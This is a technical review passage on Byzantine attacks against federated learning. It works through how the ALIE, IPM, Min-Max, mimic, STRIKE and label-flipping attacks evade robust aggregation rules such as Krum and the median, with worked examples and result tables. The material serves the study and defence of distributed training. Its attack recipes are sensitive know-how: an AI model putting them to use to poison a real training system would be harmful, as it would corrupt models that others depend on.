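Krum loses 43.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, which leaves it at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Min-Sum did more damage than Min-Max against Krum because Min-Sum's stricter limit keeps the false update closer to the centre, where Krum is more likely to select it. On FEMNIST, the honest updates lie so far apart that the Min-Max limit allows a false update that Krum easily rejects.

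### What label sorting changes

In the earlier example with sorted data and a pixel that identifies sevens, two of the 20 honest workers send −0.9 for the pixel's weight and 18 send 0. The mean is −0.09 and the standard deviation is 0.27. If every worker instead held a random mixture of digits and used 32 images per batch, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be only about 0.048.

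An attacker wants the server's output for this weight to be higher than −0.09, so that the model learns the sevens more slowly or unlearns them. Adding a quarter of a standard deviation gives −0.078 on the mixed data and about −0.02 on the sorted data. If the server adopts the attacker's value, the model learns from this weight at 87% of the correct speed on the mixed data and 25% on the sorted data. The same $z$ shifts the update almost six times as far on the sorted data. But subtracting a quarter of a standard deviation there gives about −0.16, which would speed up learning. ALIE shifts every coordinate in the same direction regardless of the mean's sign, so it can help training in some coordinates and harm it in others.

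The honest values are more spread out, and they also no longer follow a bell curve. Under ALIE's rule, eight honest workers should be more than a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, and eight should be more than a quarter above it. The actual counts are two and 18. Most honest workers send 0, so the median is 0, and five Byzantine workers who send −0.02 do not control it. Whatever values they send, neither the median nor a trimmed mean that drops five values from each end can become positive. For this weight, the median and trimmed mean already fail without an attacker, and the attack cannot make them worse.

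*Exploit Gradient Skewness* (2025) makes the same criticism of the older attacks: they use the large variance of honest gradients but ignore their skew, the way most values bunch on one side of the mean. (Its own attack, STRIKE, exploits the skew directly.)

Krum compares whole vectors, so a skewed weight does not protect it. In the example with one pixel per class, honest gradients from different classes are a squared distance of 1.8 apart. A Byzantine vector $-\varepsilon\bar g$ is at a squared distance of $0.81+0.09(1+\varepsilon)^2$ from each of them, or 0.92 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Krum selects the Byzantine vector because its score is lower, about 12.9 compared with about 26.2 for each honest gradient, and the model takes a small step backwards. The same happens with a sign-flipped mean, whose squared distance from every honest gradient is 1.17.

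If the attacker instead moves $z$ standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate, the squared distance is $0.81(1+z^2)$. These two formulas give the strength each method would use with 20 honest and five Byzantine workers.

| Strength set by | $\varepsilon$, along the reversed mean | $z$, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Karimireddy and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Min-Sum limit | 2.0 | 1.0 |
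| Min-Max limit | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Largest strength that Krum still selects | 2.9 | 1.3 |

In this example, the difference determines whether ALIE works. Suppose the attacker adds the standard deviations instead of subtracting them, so that the shift is harmful. The inner product of its vector with the honest mean is then $0.09-0.216z$. At $z=0.25$ this is still positive, so Krum's output still reduces the loss, at about 40% of the honest mean's rate. The loss starts to rise only when $z$ exceeds 0.42, which the Min-Sum limit easily allows.

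Experiments on real data also show that these attacks work better when honest workers' updates differ more. Baruch and colleagues had already named high variance between workers' gradients as the condition for ALIE in the conference version of their paper, and Karimireddy and colleagues write that ALIE and IPM are much stronger on non-IID data. In 2021 Shejwalkar and Houmansadr made MNIST and a dataset of shopping records increasingly non-IID and found that every attack they tested did more damage. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports that colluding ALIE and IPM attackers could manipulate many defences on non-IID CIFAR-10 when three of the ten workers were Byzantine.

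The newest figures come from *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026), which tested one defence on increasingly uneven Dirichlet splits. The table gives the best test accuracy reached during training.

| Attack | IID | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 84.2% |
| Sign flipping, 60% Byzantine | 87.8% | 87.1% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
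| IPM, 70% Byzantine | 82.7% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 66.9% |

Uneven data lowers accuracy even without an attacker, so the damage from an attack is the drop from the no-attack accuracy in the top row. For IPM, this drop grows from 8.3 points on IID data to 17.3 at $\alpha=0.2$, and for sign flipping it grows from 3.2 to 8.9. The attackers are a majority here, which no rule based on the updates alone can withstand, so the growth in damage is a more useful result than the absolute accuracies, which are weak evidence about Krum or the median.

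### Choosing the strength

An attack with a fixed $z$ or $\varepsilon$ may be too weak on data sorted by label to test a defence properly. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity*, a 2025 workshop paper, recalibrates ALIE and IPM to the larger variance of non-IID data and tests them on standard benchmark datasets divided in several ways. After calibration, these two older attacks became significantly more effective and often did more damage than Min-Max and Min-Sum. The paper also argues that attacks designed for non-IID data tend to be impractical because they need access to honest gradients or a compute-intensive optimisation. It concludes that existing defences can degrade dramatically and that claims of robustness need to be re-evaluated.

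The table of strengths suggests one explanation for this result. Min-Max and Min-Sum adapt to the honest spread, but their limits come from distances between honest updates, which are only a guess at what a rule will accept. In the example, Min-Max stops at $\varepsilon=2.3$, while Krum would accept 2.9, so a calibrated attack along the same direction can go further. Against a stricter rule, Min-Max could go too far and a weaker attack could do more harm, as Krum's results on FEMNIST indicate.

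An attacker that knows the honest updates and the server's rule can test each strength against the rule. Starting from $\varepsilon=10$ in the example, the halving search by Fang and colleagues would try 10, 5 and 2.5 and settle on 2.5. The search by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr continues in ever smaller steps, up after a success and down after a failure, and would get close to 2.9. For the median and the trimmed mean, which don't select a single update, they look for the strength that moves the output furthest from the honest mean.

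The attack that moves the output furthest in one round may not do the most damage to the trained model. An output of −0.16 is 0.07 away from the mean of −0.09, yet it helps the model learn sevens. In the 2021 results for FEMNIST with a trimmed mean, the attack tailored to that rule lowered accuracy by 24.3 points, while Min-Max, which does not use the rule, lowered it by 29.7. A search that measured the inner product with the honest mean would avoid choosing outputs that help the model, but it would still optimize for only one round at a time.

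Some recent experiments let attackers tune their attacks as part of the standard set-up. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), workers exchange updates directly instead of through a server. The Byzantine workers look at the honest updates each recipient has received and set the parameters of sign flipping, IPM or ALIE to suit the aggregation rule. They may also send different vectors to different recipients.

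*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) sets the strength of its ALIE and IPM variants with a *line search*, which tries a range of values and keeps the one with the most impact. It tests the attacks on logistic regression trained on MNIST, using Dirichlet splits at $\alpha=1$, which the paper calls highly heterogeneous, and $\alpha=5$. Both splits are far less heterogeneous than sorting by label.

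The original ALIE rule fails in one of these tests, which has 40 honest workers and one Byzantine worker. To form a majority of 21 out of 41, the attacker would need 20 honest workers whose values lie beyond its own. The target probability is then $20/40=0.5$, which gives $z=0$, so the attacker would send the honest mean. A line search can still find a harmful attack strength, because the attacker can move the output of a rule such as the trimmed mean without controlling the median.

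## How do attackers exploit which honest worker holds which class?

ALIE, IPM and Min-Max build a false vector from the mean and spread of the honest updates. When the data is split by label, an attacker can also do harm by sending several copies of one honest worker's update, which gives that worker's classes extra weight.

### Copying one honest worker

All the Byzantine workers pick the same honest worker and send exactly what it sends, which Karimireddy and colleagues call the *mimic* attack. No single message can be identified as false, because the honest worker sends the same vector.

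If $\delta$ is the Byzantine fraction, $\bar g$ the honest mean and $x_\star$ the copied update, a plain average returns

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g+\delta\,x_\star.$$

In the earlier example with a pixel that identifies sevens, two of the 20 honest workers send −0.9 and the rest send 0, for a mean of −0.09. If five Byzantine workers copy a worker that holds sevens, the average of all 25 updates is $7\times(-0.9)/25=-0.252$, and the model learns sevens 2.8 times as fast as it should. If they copy a worker that holds another digit, the average is $2\times(-0.9)/25=-0.072$, and the model learns sevens 20% too slowly.

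The attack works like a change in the dataset's class proportions. Erbani and colleagues give a formula that weights each class's gradient by its share. Under this formula, five copies of a worker with sevens raise the share of sevens in the average from 10% to 28% and lower every other digit's share to 8%. A model can still learn all ten digits from data with these proportions.

Robust rules can magnify the imbalance. In the example with one pixel per class, seven of the 25 updates are now identical: the five copies, the original and the update from the other worker with sevens. Krum adds up the squared distances to 18 neighbours, which gives each of these seven updates a score of 21.6 and each of the others 30.6. It therefore returns the sevens' gradient in every round. The geometric median moves only part of the way towards that gradient, but further than the average does. The table shows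 how much weight each rule gives to the classes at the start of training.

| Rule | Copied class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mean | 10% | 10% |
| Plain average | 28% | 8% |
| Geometric median | 38% | 7% |
| Krum | 100% | 0% |

The table omits the coordinate-wise median because it returns 0 for all the identifying pixels, with or without the attack. Real digits share pixels, so the copies can change the median there. Without the copies, the median of the 20 honest values lies between the 10th and the 11th. Five copies can move it as far as the 8th or the 13th, and if the copied worker's value ranks anywhere from 8th to 13th, the median equals that value.

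Karimireddy and colleagues also simulated the attack on random vectors whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. All three robust rules had a larger error than plain averaging, with the geometric median slightly better than the other two. When Krum returns the copied update, its error is the distance from that update to the honest mean. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, the plain average moves only a fifth of that distance, so its squared error is 25 times smaller.

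### Can the server spot the copies?

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a mimic cannot be distinguished from a real worker, so the server cannot filter it out. This is true of each message alone, but six identical vectors in one round stand out because honest workers draw random batches, and two of them will almost never send exactly the same update. A server that kept only one of each set of identical updates would defeat the simplest form of the attack.

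An attacker with the honest workers' data can avoid this by having each Byzantine worker draw its own batches from the target's 3,000 images and send the resulting gradients. The updates then vary as much as those of honest workers with the same data. The server therefore can't distinguish the attack from a case where seven honest workers hold images of the digit 7, and in that case the plain average would be the right answer.

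This version doesn't need the honest updates or even the target's images. Five participants who trained honestly on their own pictures of a single digit would have much the same effect.

### Choosing whom to copy

Any fixed honest worker can serve as the target, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, but they also give a rule for choosing one. For about the first epoch, meaning one pass over the data, the attacker records the honest updates $x_i^t$ and finds the direction $z$ in which they vary most:

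$$z=\arg\max_{\lVert z\rVert=1}\;\sum_{t}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\bigl(z^\top(x_i^t-\mu)\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the recorded updates. The target is the worker whose updates lie furthest along this direction:

$$i_\star=\arg\max_{i\in\mathcal H}\Bigl|\sum_t z^\top x_i^t\Bigr|.$$

Suppose four honest workers repeatedly send (3, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 0). Their mean is (0, 0), and their variance is greatest along the first axis, at 3 compared with 0.5 along the second, so the attacker copies the worker that sends (3, 0). In the standard set-up, with 3,000 images per worker and batches of 32, the recording phase lasts about 94 of the 600 rounds.

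Storing every update of a large model would take a lot of memory, so the attacker refines its estimate of $z$ each round with Oja's method, a standard way to find the main direction of variation in a stream of vectors. In the paper's appendix, the attacker chooses again in every round after the recording phase, taking the worker with the largest $z^\top x_i^t$, so the target can change, whereas the main text describes a fixed one. The appendix's rule for these rounds also drops the absolute value, so the choice depends on the arbitrary sign of $z$. With $z=(-1,0)$, the attacker in the example would switch to one of the three workers at −1.

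This selection rule requires access to every honest worker's updates for about an epoch. To copy a fixed worker, the attacker only has to read that worker's message in each round before sending its own. Neither version requires knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. The attackers in *XFED* neither coordinate nor see anyone else's updates, which the paper describes as a particular difficulty in getting past robust rules.

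### Results on MNIST

In the 2022 version of their paper, Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. They trained for 600 rounds without momentum and ran each test three times. The table gives test accuracy (%) under attack.

| Rule | Shuffled data | Sorted data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.20 ± 0.21 | 92.73 ± 0.32 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 ± 0.25 | 78.93 ± 9.27 |
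| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 ± 0.12 | 64.27 ± 3.70 |
| Krum | 90.36 ± 0.25 | 37.33 ± 6.78 |

Plain averaging, which a single Byzantine worker can control completely, was the most accurate of these four rules on the sorted data. It lost half a point compared with shuffled data, while Krum lost 53. (Centred clipping also held up well, at 91.53%.)

Copying does little harm on shuffled data because any worker's images are a fair sample of the whole set. Krum probably returns the copied update on shuffled data too. If honest updates differ only by independent noise, the copied one has five neighbours at distance zero and so the lowest score. The model then learns from one worker's 3,000 images, which are enough to reach about 90% accuracy.

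On sorted data, one worker's images show only one or two digits, and a model that classified only those digits correctly would reach at most about 20% accuracy. Krum's 37% accuracy means the model classified at least four digits correctly in some runs, so the server can't have used the same worker's update in every round. A target that changes from round to round would explain this.

Both columns show results under attack, so the difference between them combines the effect of sorting the data with the effect of copying when the data is sorted. The paper's tests without an attacker aren't comparable because they used imbalanced data and 4,500 rounds. Sorting alone may explain much of the coordinate-wise median's 27-point loss, since the median fails in the pixel example without any attack.

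### Honest updates that crowd on one side

Mimic gives extra weight to one honest worker. A second kind of attack places corrupted updates within a dense group of honest updates that lies to one side of the honest mean. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, call this arrangement *gradient skew*. Defences tend to favour updates that lie close together, so they already favour this group. The corrupted updates strengthen that bias and make the remaining honest updates look like outliers.

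To look for skew, Liu and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 honest workers and a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.1$, then plotted the updates from six random rounds in two dimensions. In each plot, many updates clustered away from the mean, and plots for FEMNIST and a subset of ImageNet looked the same. The plots suggest skew but don't measure it, because they were made with locally linear embedding, which preserves each point's relation to its neighbours but distorts the overall shape. They note that the honest mean in such a plot need not be the mean of the plotted points.

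### How STRIKE works

Their attack, STRIKE, has two stages. The first looks for the dense group using a rule of thumb from the statistician Karl Pearson: in a skewed distribution, the most common value and the median lie on the same side of the mean. The attacker therefore searches from the honest mean $\bar g$ towards the coordinate-wise median $g_{\text{med}}$. It computes how far each honest update lies in this direction,

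$$p_i=\left\langle g_i,\;\frac{g_{\text{med}}-\bar g}{\lVert g_{\text{med}}-\bar g\rVert}\right\rangle,$$

and selects the $n-2f$ updates with the highest values as the group $S$. Adding the $f$ Byzantine updates makes $n-f$, which is the number of honest workers the server expects. If the attack succeeds, the server accepts these and treats the $f$ honest workers left out of $S$ as the attackers. (The paper's pseudocode selects $n-f$ updates, which would be all the honest ones, but its text and formulas use $n-2f$.)

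In the second stage, the attacker places its updates as far from the honest mean as it can without leaving the group. Every Byzantine worker sends

$$g_b=\bar g_S+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_S-\bar g)\odot\sigma_S,$$

where $\bar g_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the group's mean and its standard deviation in each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The strength $\alpha$ is as large as possible while $g_b$ is no further from any member of $S$ than the two most distant members are from each other. A search that repeatedly halves an interval finds this value. This is the Min-Max limit, applied to the group instead of to all the honest updates.

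Suppose there are ten workers, two of them Byzantine, and the honest ones send 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 7 and 11. The mean is 3 and the median is 1.5, so the search moves downwards and selects the six smallest values. Their mean is 1, and no two of them differ by more than 2. The Byzantine workers can send values as low as 0, because anything lower would be more than 2 away from the honest workers that send 2. A server that averaged the eight most tightly grouped values would keep the six smallest honest values and the two false zeros, and return 0.75 instead of the honest mean of 3.

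In the example with sevens, the mean for the identifying pixel is −0.09 and the median is 0, so the group consists of 15 workers that send 0. Their values are identical, so $\alpha$ has no effect and the Byzantine workers also send 0. For this weight, STRIKE sends the same value as a mimic that copies a worker without sevens.

The search can also fail to single out a group. In the example with one pixel per class, every honest update has the same $p_i$, so the choice of 15 is arbitrary. A dense group is more likely if some classes are larger than others or have similar gradients. STRIKE's advantage is therefore not necessarily greatest on a balanced, fully sorted dataset, even though honest workers disagree most there.

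### STRIKE's results

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with sign flipping, ALIE, IPM, Min-Max, Min-Sum and mimic, with a fifth of the workers Byzantine. They divided CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-12, the ImageNet subset, among 50 workers with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.5$, and divided FEMNIST by writer. They tested seven defences, including DnC, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published with their attacks. DnC discards the updates that lie furthest along the direction of greatest variance, which a mimic also uses to choose its target. The table shows test accuracy (%) for four of the defences.

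| Data | Defence | Mimic | Strongest of the six older attacks | STRIKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 56.0 | 47.6 (IPM) | 42.9 |
| | Median | 52.6 | 49.2 (ALIE) | 48.3 |
| | Geometric median | 53.6 | 53.6 (mimic) | 52.9 |
| | DnC | 62.1 | 60.8 (sign flipping) | 59.2 |
| ImageNet-12 | Multi-Krum | 66.9 | 52.7 (IPM) | 27.2 |
| | Median | 59.4 | 51.4 (ALIE) | 43.0 |
| | Geometric median | 60.5 | 59.7 (sign flipping) | 43.3 |
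| | DnC | 69.1 | 59.8 (sign flipping) | 53.4 |
| FEMNIST | Multi-Krum | 83.2 | 62.1 (Min-Sum) | 22.1 |
| | Median | 74.0 | 58.4 (ALIE) | 55.2 |
| | Geometric median | 83.9 | 66.2 (ALIE) | 39.4 |
| | DnC | 82.2 | 75.4 (Min-Max) | 17.6 |

The paper's headline claim is that STRIKE "improves upon the best baseline by 57.84%" against DnC on FEMNIST. This is the difference in percentage points between 75.40% accuracy under Min-Max and 17.56% under STRIKE, and it is the comparison in the table most favourable to STRIKE. On CIFAR-10, STRIKE's advantage over the best older attack is less than two points for three of these four defences. Liu and colleagues suggest that FEMNIST and ImageNet-12 have more skew than CIFAR-10, but they do not measure it.

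The comparison also favours STRIKE because the experimenters tuned it but not ALIE or IPM. They multiplied STRIKE's $\alpha$ by eight factors between 0.25 and 2 and reported the one that left the lowest accuracy. They fixed ALIE at $z=1.5$ and IPM at $\varepsilon=0.1$, although calibration can make both much stronger. On ImageNet-12, STRIKE beat the older attacks against nearly every defence even without tuning, so tuning explains only part of its lead there. The paper gives no untuned results for FEMNIST.

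Mimic was much weaker on FEMNIST than on sorted MNIST, and these four defences reached between 74% and 84% accuracy under it. One likely reason is that a FEMNIST worker usually holds many different characters, so copying one worker over-weights a handwriting style more than a class.

STRIKE also did well against *nearest-neighbour mixing*, in which the server replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, before applying another rule. On ImageNet-12, mixing lowered accuracy under STRIKE for all three rules tested, including from 53.4% to 38.9% for DnC. This may be because averaging with neighbours draws updates towards the dense group.

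### What STRIKE has to know

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every honest update in the current round but not the server's rule. The tuned results require more than this knowledge, because choosing the best of eight factors takes full training runs against the actual defence.

They report no tests in which the attacker must estimate the honest updates from its own workers' data. When the data is sorted by label, such estimates would not show which side of the mean the other workers' updates cluster on.

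Computing the false update also takes time. On ImageNet-12 it took 12.1 seconds, compared with an average of 11.8 seconds for an honest worker's local training. An attacker that had to wait for the honest updates before starting would reply after about twice the normal time. This delay has no effect in a simulation, but it would matter if the server had a deadline.

### Later tests and other attacks called "mimic"

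Mimic has since become a routine test. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses it alongside ALIE, IPM and sign flipping. Its attacker adjusts the strength of IPM in every round to move the server's output as far as possible from the honest mean. Mimic has no strength to adjust, so the attacker can only choose which honest worker to copy. It chooses with an existing heuristic instead of testing each one against the aggregation rule.

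*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) also combines six attacks in one run with 25 workers. Only one of the workers is a mimic when six are Byzantine, and only two are when twelve are Byzantine. Accuracy fell as the data became more uneven and as the number of attackers rose, but this is weak evidence about mimic itself because one or two copies add little weight to any class.

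Some papers use the name "mimic" for other attacks. *FLARE* (2025) counts ALIE and an attack of its own as "mimicry" because they imitate the statistics of honest updates, not one worker's update. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) tests a "Mimic" attack on label-sorted MNIST with 20 workers, three of them Byzantine. The attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the honest mean, which is IPM at $\varepsilon=2$ after a delay. Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing and momentum reached 91% to 92% accuracy under this attack, but this is not evidence that the defence would withstand the copying attack that left Krum at 37%.

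## If attackers can only change labels, is plain averaging safer?

Plain averaging can be more accurate than a robust rule against attackers who can only change labels, especially when the data is split among workers by label. A single Byzantine worker can control a plain average because it may send any vector, but many plausible attackers have less freedom. For instance, someone who marks spam emails as harmless corrupts the training labels without changing the software that computes the gradients.

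### What a wrong label does to a gradient

In *label flipping*, a corrupted worker follows the training protocol but trains on wrong labels. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, experimenters usually apply a fixed rule that replaces each label $y$ with $9-y$, so 7 becomes 2. In a model-dependent version, the worker gives each image the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability, which makes the loss on that image as large as possible.

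In logistic regression, an image's gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the label, times the image. An attacker that can change only the label therefore can't make the gradient longer than $\sqrt2$ times the length of the image, and the gradient stays zero for the weights on dark pixels. In the example with one pixel per class, a worker that relabels its sevens as twos changes two values for the weights on the sevens' pixel. It sends 0.1 instead of −0.9 for the class "seven", and −0.9 instead of 0.1 for the class "two". It can't send a value like the −70 that controlled the average of five numbers.

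### One class or the whole dataset

In the standard label-sorted test, the Byzantine workers can read all the data, so they can relabel all of it or only one class. Suppose again that there are 20 honest workers, two for each digit, and five Byzantine ones.

If all five compute their gradients on the whole dataset with flipped labels, plain averaging in effect trains on data with 20% of each class mislabelled. For an image of a seven, the model learns to predict "seven" with 80% probability and "two" with 20%, so it still classifies every digit correctly. With Krum, accuracy falls to zero. At the start of training, the squared distance is 1.01 between the flipped gradient and every honest one, and 1.8 between honest gradients from different classes. The flipped gradient scores about 14 and the honest ones about 27, so Krum selects the flipped one in every round, and the model learns to call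 every seven a two.

If the five attackers relabel only sevens, they outnumber the two honest workers that hold sevens. The model then gives each seven a 71% probability of being a two and misclassifies all of them, but it still learns the other nine digits. Making the model misclassify a digit takes more than two workers' worth of relabelled images, so five attackers can do this to at most two digits, and plain averaging keeps at least 80% accuracy. The model-dependent version is weaker here because the least likely label keeps changing, so the nine wrong labels end up at about 8% each and the correct one remains the most likely at 29%.

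### Why averaging can have the smaller error

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, make the general case for averaging. If $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest updates and $\bar b$ the mean of the poisoned ones, the plain average is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g+\delta\,\bar b=\bar g+\delta\,(\bar b-\bar g).$$

If a fraction $\delta$ of workers is corrupted and every poisoned gradient lies within a distance $A$ of the honest mean, the error of plain averaging is at most $\delta A$. An attacker that can send any vector can make $A$ arbitrarily large, but changing only labels limits it. For logistic regression with $K$ classes and nonnegative inputs, Peng and colleagues prove that $A$ is at most $2\sqrt K$ times the largest norm of any worker's average input.

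The error of a robust rule depends instead on how much the honest workers disagree. Peng and colleagues measure this disagreement by $\xi$, the largest distance from an honest worker's full gradient to the honest mean. They call a rule *ρ-robust* if its error is at most $\rho$ times the largest distance from an honest update to the honest mean. As with the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, no rule can have a $\rho$ below $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the workers are poisoned. The table compares the two error limits.

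| Poisoned workers | Plain average | Best possible ρ-robust rule | Averaging has the lower limit if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10\,A$ | $0.125\,\xi$ | $A<1.25\,\xi$ |
| 20% | $0.20\,A$ | $0.33\,\xi$ | $A<1.67\,\xi$ |
| 30% | $0.30\,A$ | $0.75\,\xi$ | $A<2.5\,\xi$ |

After many rounds with momentum, the remaining squared gradient is of order $\delta^2A^2$ for averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ for a robust rule, with the same constant in both bounds. Peng and colleagues prove that no algorithm that treats all workers alike can guarantee less than order $\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2)$. Averaging is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when $A$ and $\xi$ are similar.

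Sorting by label makes $A$ and $\xi$ similar because it increases $\xi$, while the limit on $A$ depends only on the images. With nine honest workers, each holding all the data for one of ten classes, the proven bounds show only that $A$ is at most about eight times $\xi$, assuming that poisoned and honest images are about equally bright. But averaging needs $A/\xi$ to be below 1.25 when 10% of workers are poisoned. The case for averaging therefore rests on measurements, which support it. Peng and colleagues found $A$ close to $\xi$ when each worker held one class. In the example with one pixel per class, $A$ starts at $1.12\,\xi$ if the attackers relabel a single class and at $0.5\,\xi$ if they relabel the whole dataset.

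### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Peng and colleagues used ten workers, one of them poisoned, and compared plain averaging with four defences: the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter. FABA repeatedly removes the update furthest from the mean of those that remain. LFighter, designed for label flipping, sorts the gradients into clusters and discards the smaller, denser clusters.

When each worker held one class, averaging was the most accurate rule under both fixed and model-dependent label flipping. This held for logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. No rule matched the accuracy reached without an attack, and the trimmed mean failed with both neural networks. Averaging generally remained the most accurate with two or three poisoned workers out of ten. But it was clearly the least accurate for logistic regression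 on shuffled MNIST.

For the small neural network on MNIST, they also varied how uneven the Dirichlet split was and what share of labels the poisoned worker flipped. The table gives some of the resulting test accuracies (%).

| Split | Labels flipped | Average | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | none | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 93.6 | 94.0 |
| | all | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
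| α = 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| | all | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| α = 0.03 | none | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| | all | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| α = 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| | all | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

In the rows with no flipped labels, the robust rules were between 3 and 15 points less accurate than averaging on the most uneven split. FABA and LFighter each lost about eight points, roughly what a model would lose by failing to learn one digit. At α = 0.03, LFighter was nearly nine points more accurate when the tenth worker flipped all its labels than when it flipped none. This is probably because LFighter discards a cluster in every round, and that cluster includes the poisoned worker when there is an attack but only honest workers when there isn't.

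Averaging was the best rule in 21 of the 36 combinations of split and flipping rate. But when the poisoned worker flipped all its labels, averaging was best only on the most uneven of the six splits. At α = 0.1 and 0.03, LFighter beat averaging by about 11 points. The paper's title is therefore too broad, even for label flipping.

The one-class-per-worker test also favours averaging for a reason unrelated to robustness. The poisoned worker holds the only images of its digit, so even a perfect defence could not reach much more than 90% accuracy, and a defence that removes an honest worker by mistake loses another digit. The standard set-up avoids this problem by giving all the images to honest workers.

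A server can also judge workers by their record over many rounds. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), the server adds up each worker's gradients over a window of rounds and permanently excludes any worker whose total strays too far from a typical worker's. A corrupted worker can escape exclusion only if its effect is too small to slow training much. The method seems well suited to mild attacks such as label flipping, but it assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient. On sorted data, an honest worker's deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the permitted deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so the server would eventually exclude honest workers too.

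### Attackers that can change the images too

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, conclude that defending against arbitrary messages is not excessive when attackers can only corrupt data. For a class of losses that includes strongly convex ones, they prove that the familiar lower bound on the excess loss, of order $\delta G^2/\mu$, still holds when corrupted workers can only poison their data. The trimmed mean with momentum achieves this order even when those workers send arbitrary vectors, provided that $f/n$ stays clearly below one half. Defending against arbitrary messages therefore increases the final error by at most a constant factor.

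This doesn't contradict Peng and colleagues, because the attackers in the two papers have different powers. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker choose its data points freely. Their proof uses the loss $\frac\mu4(w-x)^2$, whose gradient is $\frac\mu2(w-x)$, so an attacker can produce any gradient by choosing $x$. In logistic regression, making an image a thousand times brighter would make the gradient about a thousand times longer. Plain averaging has no guarantee against such an attacker.

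The two lower limits also agree more closely than they appear to. One contains $\delta G^2$ and the other $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $G^2$ is an average over workers and $\xi^2$ is the largest value for any worker. If a fraction $\delta$ of the honest workers lie at distance $\xi$ from the mean and the rest are near it, $G^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$, so $\delta G^2$ is about $\delta^2\xi^2$.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare fully poisoned workers with corruption spread evenly over everyone's data. If $b$ of the $m$ data points at every other worker are corrupt as well, the best achievable error is of the order of

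$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}+\frac bm\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

Concentrating a fixed amount of bad data in a few workers does more harm when workers differ from one another more than the images within each worker do. Sorting by label creates this situation. In the example with one pixel per class, the disagreement between workers starts at 0.81 and $\sigma^2$ is zero, because all images of a class are identical.

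### Label flipping beside stronger attacks

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) shows that label flipping is milder than attacks that send arbitrary vectors. The table gives MNIST accuracy (%) with 20 workers, six of them Byzantine, and 70% of the data sorted by label. The paper's own truncated-quadratic rule ignores updates beyond a certain distance from its current estimate.

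| Rule | Label flipping | Sign flipping | IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 96.1 | 9.4 | 88.0 |
| Krum (revised version) | 93.0 | 10.2 | 90.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.2 | 36.0 | 9.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 88.1 | 10.3 | 15.5 |
| Truncated quadratic | 96.5 | 93.8 | 95.8 |

Every rule stayed above 88% under label flipping, while four of the five fell below 40% under at least one of the other attacks. The comparison did not include plain averaging, so the results do not show whether it would have done better under label flipping. Under this version of IPM, each false vector is $-7$ times the honest mean, so the average would be $(14-6\times7)/20=-1.4$ times the honest mean, and the model would move backwards.

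### Networks without a server

*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to workers that exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each worker then applies a robust rule to only a few models, and the share of poisoned ones among them can be much higher than in the whole network. In a network of ten workers with one poisoned, a worker whose two neighbours include the poisoned one combines three models, counting its own, so a third of them are poisoned. At that share, the error bound for FABA becomes infinite. The bound for a suitably weighted average depends instead on the share in the whole network, which is still 10%.

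A robust rule can also stop two groups of honest workers from learning from each other. This happens when the only network path between them runs through a poisoned worker and the rule rejects that worker's model. Under averaging, the poisoned worker still passes on what it has learned from both groups, because a label-only attacker follows the protocol.

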